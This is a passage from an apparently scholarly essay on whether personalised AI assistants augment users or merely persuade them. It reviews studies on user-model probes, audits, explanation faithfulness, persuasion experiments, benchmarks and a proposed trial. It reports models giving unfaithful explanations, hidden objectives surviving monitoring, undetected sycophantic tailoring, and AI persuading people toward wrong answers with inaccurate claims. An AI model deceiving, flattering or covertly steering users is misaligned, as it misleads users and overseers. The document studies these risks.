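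Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

Many participants used the controls to see what the chatbot would tell other people. One man lowered his socioeconomic status setting, and the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman who got better answers by setting her gender to male said she was sad that the best settings did not match her profile. Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its estimates about them were right, and often less when they discovered stereotypes. Several were uncomfortable seeing the estimates at all, though one of them said she would rather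 see and adjust them than have them hidden.

This is encouraging evidence that seeing the user model can help people judge an assistant. But the participants were few and mostly students or researchers, the language model is now old, and the dashboard showed only what its designers had trained probes to find. It might show the woman that the model represented her as a college-educated adult, but not that it represented her as someone who can't cope with change, unless somebody had built a probe for that. The system also used one set of probes to display the traits and another to alter them, so the bar she read would not have measured exactly what the setting changed.

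A probe can accurately show a model's estimate of the user even when that estimate is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The mistaken estimate was more useful for understanding the advice than his actual gender would have been.

### What memory controls change

Current products give users control over stored text instead. The woman can read and correct what Claude or ChatGPT has saved about her, and ChatGPT may list some of the chats and files behind an answer. Written notes have an advantage over probes because they can cover anything in her life and she can understand them without training.

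However, editing the notes doesn't directly change what the network infers. If she deleted everything about that winter and then wrote an anxious message about moving, the assistant might again infer that she copes badly with change. TalkTuner's controls were designed to override that kind of inference, but only for four traits. A list of sources can show her that the assistant read a note, but not how much difference the note made. She would have to remove the note and ask again to find that out.

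### Specifications and audits

A user who wants to know an assistant's goals can start with what its maker has published. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long specifications of how they want their models to behave. The user can learn from these whether the company intends its assistant to respect users' choices and avoid flattering them, and can complain if the assistant does otherwise. But the specifications don't show whether the training worked, since a company may sincerely want an honest assistant and still train a sycophantic one. They also don't include the instructions that a particular business has added, such as the employer behind a staff wellbeing scheme.

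A user could ask the model to explain its choices, but models sometimes state principles that they don't follow. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

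Auditors can look for hidden objectives, which are aims that the specification doesn't mention, by questioning a model in many situations, searching its training data or examining its internal activity. If they find one, users learn something that years of conversation might never have revealed. Finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have detected a hidden objective if there were one. Young cites work by Marks and colleagues in which hidden objectives persisted even under careful monitoring.

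A study by Gema and colleagues gives some idea of how hard the search can be. It used a recent OpenAI model to read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preferences. Given one answer that followed the user's preference and one from the comparison group, the model would score the tailored answer higher about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by at most two percentage points, and made no clear difference when the preference had come from a tool. A human expert with access to the network might do better, but someone who only reads conversations will probably miss much of the tailoring.

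An assistant's goals and reasoning are harder to see when it plans and carries out long tasks. Zhu and colleagues say that how such systems break a goal into parts and decide what comes first remains largely unobservable. An audit can also become outdated, because the company may later change the model or its memory system.

### Predicting what the assistant would say

The woman may not need to see inside the assistant if she can predict what it will do. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets someone predict how the answer would change in a different case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, illustrate this with a model's explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the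 reader about how the model works. The explanations they tested, including GPT-4's, often led to wrong predictions, and the more plausible ones were no more reliable.

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a long answer, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) considers whether people can predict its content. For example, if the assistant tells the woman that loneliness is the main reason to stay, she would expect different advice if her sister lived in the new city. If she asks it to assume that her sister lives there and it still advises her to stay because of loneliness, its explanation has misled her.

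Mayne and colleagues got better results with 18 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

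If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or a third. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

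Mayne and colleagues think most of these failures occur because the models have difficulty putting reasons into words, rather than because they are attempting to hide bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, for instance, changes to education and occupation were more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changes to sex or race. This is more hopeful than deception, but it would make little difference to someone who had acted on the explanation.

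The predictors in this study were AI systems, which seriously limits what we can conclude about how much a person would learn. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that AI predictors can do well without using an explanation, by solving the original task themselves. Given only a task description and the category names, they matched more than 70 per cent of another model's classifications on several sets of texts. Mayne and colleagues subtract how well their predictors did without the explanation, so this shortcut shouldn't inflate the gains they report. But a person might still learn less than an AI system from the same text.

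### Confidence without much accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried the same kind of test on 28 people. They saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

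In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved people's predictions by two percentage points, a gain that could easily be due to chance in such a small study, and accuracy fell slightly for one type of question. Their conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions is therefore too generous. AI predictors gained far more, about 15 points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker, though they covered more models and questions. On the questions that people also answered, the AI system's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, which is a good reason not to use AI stand-ins to find out what users understand.

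The participants' notes suggest that they did best when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant, for example, read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

However, explanations don't necessarily make an assistant seem more intelligent. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion page with a built-in AI assistant. A randomly chosen group also saw a short panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output. The panel did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent, and it had no clear effect on whether people considered it competent, principled or well-meaning. Participants had a single brief encounter with output prepared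 in advance, so the study offers little evidence about an assistant that has been explaining itself to the same person for two years.

The two studies measured different things, and both results could hold for the woman. An explanation might leave her opinion of the assistant unchanged but make her surer that she knew how it would respond. She could write down the answer she expects before asking what it would advise if her sister lived in the new city. Otherwise, she may feel after reading the answer that she could have predicted it.

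## Whether a personalised explanation gives understanding or only persuades

If the assistant's reasons convince the woman that she should turn the job down, she may understand her situation better, or the assistant may only have persuaded her. She could easily feel the same in both cases.

### Understanding, persuasion and dependence

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also infer the conclusion from the reasons and reason the same way about a similar case.

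Suppose the assistant tells the woman that she was lonely in her first winter after moving because she knew nobody in the town. If she understands this, she can explain to her sister why the next summer was better. She can also infer that joining a club early would help in the new city, and that the explanation would hardly apply if three old friends already lived there. If she has merely accepted it, she can repeat that new places make her lonely, but she won't be able to say whether having three friends there would make a difference.

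Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or intends, whether or not she understands the reasons. The woman might decide to stay because of a sentence that she couldn't defend five minutes later. She might also understand the assistant's case for staying but move anyway, because she minds a lonely winter less than years of boredom. A researcher who measured only changes of mind would conclude that only the sentence had worked.

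Most persuasion is harmless, and much of it is useful. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that to manipulate someone is to influence them covertly, by deliberately exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. (They use "persuasion" more narrowly than usual, to mean only open appeals to reasons.) Suppose the assistant brings up her sister's children whenever she leans towards moving, because its developer has trained it to use whatever keeps people where they are. The children are a real reason to stay, and everything the assistant says about them may be true. On this account it is still manipulating her, because she doesn't know why they keep coming up. If the pattern had emerged from training without anyone intending it, it would not quite fit the definition, but it would affect her in the same way and could still be capture.

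Dependence is reliance that a person can no longer check, correct or give up without serious loss. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts one cannot check is often rational. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone, so even the experts had to take much of it on trust. According to Hardwig, if we have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, we have good reason to share it. For example, a patient who works out her own diagnosis will usually reach a worse one than her doctor would.

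Hardwig's argument supports relying on an assistant only on questions where there is good reason to think it is reliable. There is such a reason for the rents, but hardly for the prediction of regret. Her finding the prediction convincing is not such a reason. If the assistant could have convinced her of the opposite just as easily, her conviction is no evidence that the prediction is right.

Dependence can also accompany real understanding. A user might understand every explanation the assistant gives her and still be unable to come up with the next one herself. Or she might no longer trust its advice or be persuaded by it, but still be unable to decide without it.

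### Why the feeling of understanding is weak evidence

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then tried to explain step by step how the devices worked. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower. They seem to have mistaken being familiar with a device for knowing how it works.

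Someone reading an explanation can make a similar mistake. If she follows it easily, she feels that she understands, but following an explanation is the easiest of the abilities Hills describes. She may not notice that she lacks the others until she has to explain the point herself. A personalised explanation can be particularly easy to follow, because it uses examples from her own life and can skip whatever she would find hard. It could therefore strengthen her feeling of understanding without much improving her abilities.

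People are also poor at noticing when they have learned something false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed thousands of text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's view of a British policy. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would have weakened any correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

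### Two assistants with the same score

A better sign of understanding than how someone feels is what she does when the assistant is wrong. Imagine two assistants, A and B, that answer yes-or-no questions. People who use A end up right 90 per cent of the time when A is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong. People who use B end up right 85 per cent of the time when B is right and 55 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If each assistant is right with probability p, its users' overall accuracy is:

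accuracy with A = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

accuracy with B = 0.85p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.3p

| How often the assistant is right | Users of A | Users of B | Someone who copies every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 76% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 83.5% | 95% |
| 98% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 98% |

When the assistants are right 90 per cent of the time, both groups score 82 per cent, but they make different mistakes. Because each question has only two possible answers, A's users must be accepting its right and wrong answers at the same rate, 90 per cent. B's users accept 85 per cent of its right answers and 45 per cent of its wrong ones, so they can partly tell the two apart.

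Over 1,000 questions, A's users would accept 90 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 90 of the 900 right ones. B's users would accept 45 of the wrong answers and reject 135 of the right ones. Each group would make 180 mistakes, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could not tell the groups apart.

If the assistants improve and their users behave as before, A's users become more accurate overall than B's. When both assistants are right 98 per cent of the time, B's users accept nine fewer bad answers per 1,000 than A's users do, but they also reject 49 more good ones. A company that judged its assistant by its users' overall accuracy would then have a reason to prefer A. Its users would score higher still if they copied every answer without thinking, and the advantage of doing so would grow as the assistant improved.

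On the permissive view of augmentation, that may be the right result, because a few undetected errors about rent matter less than getting nearly everything else right. But a measure of overall accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, and a bad decision about where to live matters more than a bad takeaway. The mistakes may also have a pattern. If most of A's errors favoured the company that paid for it, A's users would accept nine out of ten of them.

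The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however good the assistant is, but they probably don't. They have less reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right, and less practice at spotting its errors, so the share of wrong answers they reject could fall below 55 per cent just as the remaining errors became harder to spot. However, users don't have to choose between catching errors and accepting good advice. If B's users learned to accept 90 per cent of its right answers and still rejected 55 per cent of the wrong ones, they would outscore A's users unless the assistants never made mistakes.

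Resisting bad advice suggests understanding but doesn't prove it. B might display a warning beside answers it is unsure of, and its users might reject those answers without understanding the subject. B's users might also have known more than A's to begin with. Someone who rejected everything would resist all bad advice too, but B's users accept most of the good advice. People who understand can also accept a wrong answer. If the woman knows how to compare salaries after rent but the assistant gives her the wrong rent, she will reason correctly to a false conclusion.

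*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment like this. People took an online quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to succeed tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude persuaded more of them than the human persuaders did, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. It raised their accuracy in the first case and lowered it in the second, so to that extent the quiz takers resembled A's users. But Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

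### How much personalisation adds

None of this shows that personalisation makes an assistant more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether it does in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), using ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. They randomly assigned each of 900 people a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

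The baseline was a debate between two people who had no information about each other. Compared with this baseline, participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side. In a simpler analysis, the difference was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 22 per cent, which could easily be chance. Human debaters who received the information gained no detectable advantage from it.

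The paper originally reported the gap between 81 and 22 per cent as a statistically significant effect of personalisation, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. They now estimate that personalisation raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 2.9 per cent to an increase of 127.6 per cent. The experiment is therefore compatible with no benefit from personalisation or a very large one. The result that personalised GPT-4 did better than human debaters still stands.

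A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of personalisation more precisely. The researchers had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain, and personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on past conversations together with nine further facts about each participant, such as age and party. They also used a second model to choose the reply that it predicted would most persuade someone with that profile. These methods added an average of 0.43 percentage points of persuasion compared with no personalisation, and none added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

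Instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked much better. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. But when one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

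Experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 support the same conclusion. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the same debaters after coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

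This suggests that persuasive explanations are not always good ones. Nobody can check 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, let alone learn to apply them to new cases. Some people may well come away better informed if the claims are true and they can absorb them, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

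Most of the effect also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. The fading therefore doesn't show that AI persuades more superficially than people do. An assistant that someone consults every day could renew its influence before it faded, but these experiments did not test that.

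### Tailoring that bears on the decision

Political opinions may be a poor guide to decisions about one's own life. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies, chosen to be about equally attractive, as long-term investments. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again.

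The study separated two kinds of personalisation. With style personalisation, the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. With context personalisation, it connected its arguments to the participant's values and to facts about their life, such as age, income and household. It might say "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The AI kept the same evidence about the companies and the same order of arguments.

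Context personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35 to 59 per cent. It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking, though the size of this effect is uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.23 to 3.38 times the odds). No effect of style personalisation remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

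These people may have had good reason to change their minds. Someone who won't need her money for 30 years should probably care more about long-term growth, and being reminded of this could help her understand which company suits her. But the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking without considering her circumstances. If they had assigned the opposite ranking, the AI would have used the same age, income and values to argue for it. A participant who learned this would have to ask whether her circumstances really favoured the ranking or whether the AI had only made them seem to.

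On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, it matters which part of the influence was hidden. Participants could tell that the AI was tailoring its arguments to them. But it presented its assigned ranking as its own judgment, so participants did not know until the researchers explained the study that it would defend that ranking whatever they said.

In another experiment, tailoring on its own made the AI less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an AI assistant then argued against them. In some conversations, the assistant explained its points through analogies with the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In some, it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The assistant was most persuasive when it did neither.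 Tailoring and warmth each reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts' evaluation, but using both together restored it to about the original level.

### Why the results differ

The results most likely differ because the experiments tailored different things. A nurse's occupation gives her no reason to approve or reject a flood budget, so an analogy with nursing may help her follow the argument but doesn't strengthen it. It may even seem like a gimmick to her. But her income and attitude to risk do affect which shares she should buy. Facts such as age and party are probably somewhere in between, since they give a rough idea of which political arguments someone will like but seldom settle what she should conclude.

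Personalisation may also matter less when an AI system can make many arguments. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument would have mattered. In the larger political experiments, the models could offer one argument after another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may work partly because it raises the chance that a person meets the argument she is most receptive to. If so, a model that makes 37 claims needs less information about the person to reach her with that argument.

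The apparent effect of personalisation also depends on which outcome is measured. The investors were comparing three companies that were almost equally good, so a slight influence could reverse the order of two of them. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by about 27 points with or without context personalisation. So personalisation may have had a fairly small effect on what people thought and a larger one on which option came first. Even a small effect could matter to the woman, because it could decide her choice between two nearly equal jobs.

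Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the debates and the investment experiment were much smaller than the political study, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The studies also cover different decisions and different kinds of tailoring, so averaging their results into one figure for the power of personalisation would be a mistake. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that adding facts about someone to a political argument does little on average to make it more persuasive, while connecting advice to the parts of her life that bear on a finely balanced decision may do a good deal more.

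Even the most thorough of these profiles contained much less information than two years of conversations would. The AI in the investment experiment had a questionnaire about each person's circumstances, values and personality, but no record of what had changed that person's mind before. Such a record could make an assistant considerably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, but they are referring to friends and doctors, and their own participants talked to strangers.

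### Feeling influenced and being influenced

People could at least correct for an assistant's influence if they could tell how strong it was. The investors could tell to some extent, since those who received context personalisation rated the AI's influence on them at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the others, and they had changed their rankings more often. Yet Rahman and colleagues found no detectable difference between these investors and the others in how they rated the AI's trustworthiness, its intelligence or the correctness of its ranking. A company that tested both versions by asking users to rate them would probably have concluded that personalisation made no difference.

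The AI still influenced participants who noticed its influence. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people who find an argument good will report that it influenced them and be glad of it. But the participants who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they started furthest from it, and they rated the ranking as less correct than others did. They seem to have moved towards advice they still doubted.

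People can also feel persuaded when their opinions have barely moved. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in Britain discussed a subject such as space exploration with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model an opinion and made it either extraverted or introverted. Participants rated the model as more persuasive, competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed with them. Matching the model's personality to theirs had little effect on their ratings or how much their opinions changed, and introverts liked the introverted model less than extraverts did.

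Part of that contrast is to be expected. People who already agree with a model have less room to move towards it, although Eder and colleagues point out that only 3 per cent of participants had reached the end of the scale. People's answers also vary a little from one occasion to the next, and those who give an unusually strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. If the model opposed their view, this shift would look like persuasion. Every participant talked to a model, so the experiment can't show how much opinions would have shifted without one.

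The ratings are harder to dismiss. When someone calls an assistant persuasive, she may mean that it put her own view well. Hearing this is pleasant, which is partly how sycophancy works, but it isn't evidence that her view is right.

Experiments that measure persuasion by how much people change their opinions also miss the cases in which an assistant persuades someone to keep the opinion she already has. If the woman is frightened of moving one evening, and the assistant gives her three reasons from her own life for staying, she will end the conversation with the same opinion, but she may be less willing to reconsider it in the morning.

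## How to test whether an assistant augments its user

Like changes of opinion, other measures can mislead. How well people decide with an assistant doesn't show what they could do alone, and testing them without it can't establish whether they will still stand by those decisions a year later. A test for augmentation therefore has to measure several things, and people with different views of augmentation will care about different ones.

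| Condition | View that demands it | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person and the assistant do better than the person alone | A more capable pair is enough | Compare the decisions of people who have the assistant with those of people who don't | People with the assistant decide no better, or worse |
| Unaided performance holds or rises | The person's own thinking must change | Give everyone new problems without AI, some time after the help ends | Former users do worse than people who practised alone |
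| The user can predict and question the assistant | The assistant must be intelligible | Change one fact and ask the user what the assistant will now advise | The user is confident but predicts wrongly |
| The user rejects its wrong advice | The user must remain the judge | Plant errors in some of its answers | The user accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones |
| The user still endorses the decision later | The user must remain the judge | Ask months later, and again after explaining how the assistant influenced the choice | The user would not choose the same way again, or disowns the reasons |
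| The user can correct or leave the assistant without serious loss | The user must remain the judge; the assistant must be intelligible | Have the user correct a false note, then do without the assistant | The false note still affects the advice, or the user can't decide without help |

The second condition's weak form, which is enough for someone who worries only about lost skills, requires that people perform no worse without the assistant than they did before. Its strong form, which Carter and Nielsen's cognitive transformation calls for, requires people to gain something. Defenders of the permissive view also have reason to care about wrong advice, because accepting it worsens the decisions the user and assistant make together.

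### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants without any users. It scored 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model, o3, started each answer at ten points and deducted some for each fault on a list. In one test, a student asks for guidance on a statistics problem but not the explanation itself. An answer that gives the complete solution loses seven points.

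In the tests about important decisions, the user asks the model to decide and promises to act on its answer. The typical response expressed hesitation but still recommended something. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent on these tests, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. But Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1 per cent. Those tests involved users with odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes that outweighed money, and a model scored well if it went along with those values. A model that obeys the user can therefore do well on one behaviour and badly on another, which is a good reason not to add the scores together. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

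The main weakness is that nobody learns or decides anything in these tests. An assistant could decline to choose the woman's job for her and then steer her towards one over the next 20 conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single messages, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

A personalised assistant may read stored notes along with each question, so researchers need to test it with the notes included, since extra text can change how a model behaves. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked far fewer clarifying questions when researchers added almost anything to the message, even a request to be a helpful assistant, though the other models didn't seem as sensitive.

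People also disagree about what good behaviour looks like here. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate a sample of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. So o3 is a reasonable stand-in for the average rater, but that average doesn't show how much people disagree.

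### The augmentation factor

Other researchers have tried to express augmentation as a single number. Fulbright (2022), in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, defines an "augmentation factor":

augmentation factor = cognitive work by the machine ÷ cognitive work by the person

Cognitive work is roughly the total change a process makes to the complexity of information, including any intermediate results it discards. The factor is 0 for a person working alone, rises above 1 when the machine does more of the work than the person, and has no upper limit.

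Suppose that comparing two job offers takes 100 units of cognitive work. At first a woman does 40 units, by choosing what to compare and checking the rents, and her assistant does 60. Her augmentation factor is the assistant's work divided by hers, or 1.5. Two years later she does 5 units and the assistant does 95, so the factor is 19. By this measure she is more than 12 times as augmented, even though the comparison is no better and she may no longer know why it subtracts the rent.

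The factor would fall if the assistant taught her to make the comparison herself, because she would then do more of the work. It would rise if the assistant did a lot of unnecessary work. The factor measures how the pair divides the work, so someone could as easily use it to measure replacement.

*Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?* (2024) describes levels of augmentation ranging from the person doing all the thinking to the person doing none. In *AI as Cognitive Amplifier*, An (2025) notes that the factor is undefined when the machine does everything, and infers that amplification requires a human contribution. But the formula excludes only a contribution of exactly zero, and the factor is highest when the person contributes almost nothing.

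Fulbright acknowledges that none of the measures he reviews can distinguish easy from hard thinking. In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (2022), he calls measures like the augmentation factor "interesting conceptually but useless in a practical sense" because the quantities they depend on are so hard to calculate.

He proposes measuring results instead. In his case study, 46 students had ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from harming the grass at a shooting range. Some received hints he had chosen to steer them towards changing the targets, for example by making them from fertiliser. Students with hints scored 74 per cent higher on "cognitive accuracy", the tendency to produce the preferred kind of answer. This measure is much easier to calculate, but the experimenter decides which answers to prefer. If the preferred answer were a sponsor's wine, AI glasses that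 got diners to order it would count as greatly improving their cognitive accuracy.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose better measures. They calculate how far the person and the AI together outperform whichever does better alone, and how fast the person's unaided performance changes. They call it amplification only if the pair does better than either alone and the person's unaided performance does not fall.

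The first requirement is strict because the person and the assistant must achieve synergy, not just do better than the person alone. The second measures the person directly, which the augmentation factor never does, but without a comparison group, someone's score might fall because the later test was harder. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

### A trial with three groups

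Most of the conditions in the table require real users. Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing what people retain from AI tools that help them check claims. Much of it would also work for decisions like the woman's. Suppose researchers recruit people who expect to choose between jobs within a few months.

1. Everyone compares several pairs of imaginary job offers without AI, and writes down what they want from work and why. The researchers exclude anyone who can't manage the simplest comparisons at this stage, before an assistant can carry weaker participants through.
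2. The researchers randomly assign people to no assistant, a generic assistant or a personalised one. Both assistants use the same model, but only the personalised one keeps notes and past conversations. All three groups fill in the same profile, since describing one's aims might be useful in itself.
3. For eight weeks, all the groups spend the same time on imaginary job offers. They can search the web but can't use any other AI. The groups with assistants may also consult them about their own job searches.
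4. In the last two weeks, both assistants give wrong advice on one in five of the imaginary offers.
5. Before losing the assistant, users question it about its advice, then predict what it would say if one fact were different. This tests the counterfactual simulatability of its explanations on people instead of AI predictors.
6. Ten days later, everyone takes a test without AI, using problems they haven't seen.
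7. Two, six and twelve months after participants choose a real job, or decide to stay where they are, the researchers ask whether they would make the same choice again.

The planted errors might include a wrong rent or a comparison that leaves out the commute. Both assistants make the same errors, but the personalised one can explain them in terms of the user's life. The errors should concern only made-up facts, so that nobody applies a false rule to a real decision, and the researchers should correct them after the unaided test.

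To score the responses, researchers can ask for people's own answers before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a measure called relative self-reliance:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right answers that wrong advice contradicted

If wrong advice contradicts ten of the woman's right answers and she keeps six, her score is 0.6. A matching measure records how often she gives up a wrong answer for right advice. Together, the two measures distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, which overall accuracy didn't do for the two imaginary assistants with the same score. Counting how often people switch to the assistant's answer wouldn't do it either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that such counts describe reliance without showing whether it was appropriate.

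Trust questionnaires are no substitute for testing the assistant either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and argues that ratings of trust don't measure this. Twenty of the studies used novices, whereas the woman is the leading expert on her own life, so their results may not apply to her.

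However, asking people to answer first makes them think before they see the advice, which they may not do at home. The researchers could ask only a random half of the users to answer first. For the other half, they could measure how much of each error in the advice reaches the final decision, much as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) did after inserting plausible misinformation into a model's answers.

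The timing of corrections matters too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a model. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable model and 48 per cent for the unreliable one.

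The questions were deliberately hard, so people had little knowledge to check the advice against. But the woman won't get prompt feedback on her choice either, so a trial that corrected each error immediately would make users seem better at judging advice than they are likely to be in her position. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than just stating the answer, so the trial should present the errors in conversation.

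### The session without help

Researchers shouldn't just compare how people score with an assistant and later without it. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people may do worse after losing an assistant only because they have lost a useful tool, not because they have changed. It is fairer to compare their unaided scores with those of the group that never had an assistant. Researchers also can't use scores with the assistant in place of unaided scores. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it.

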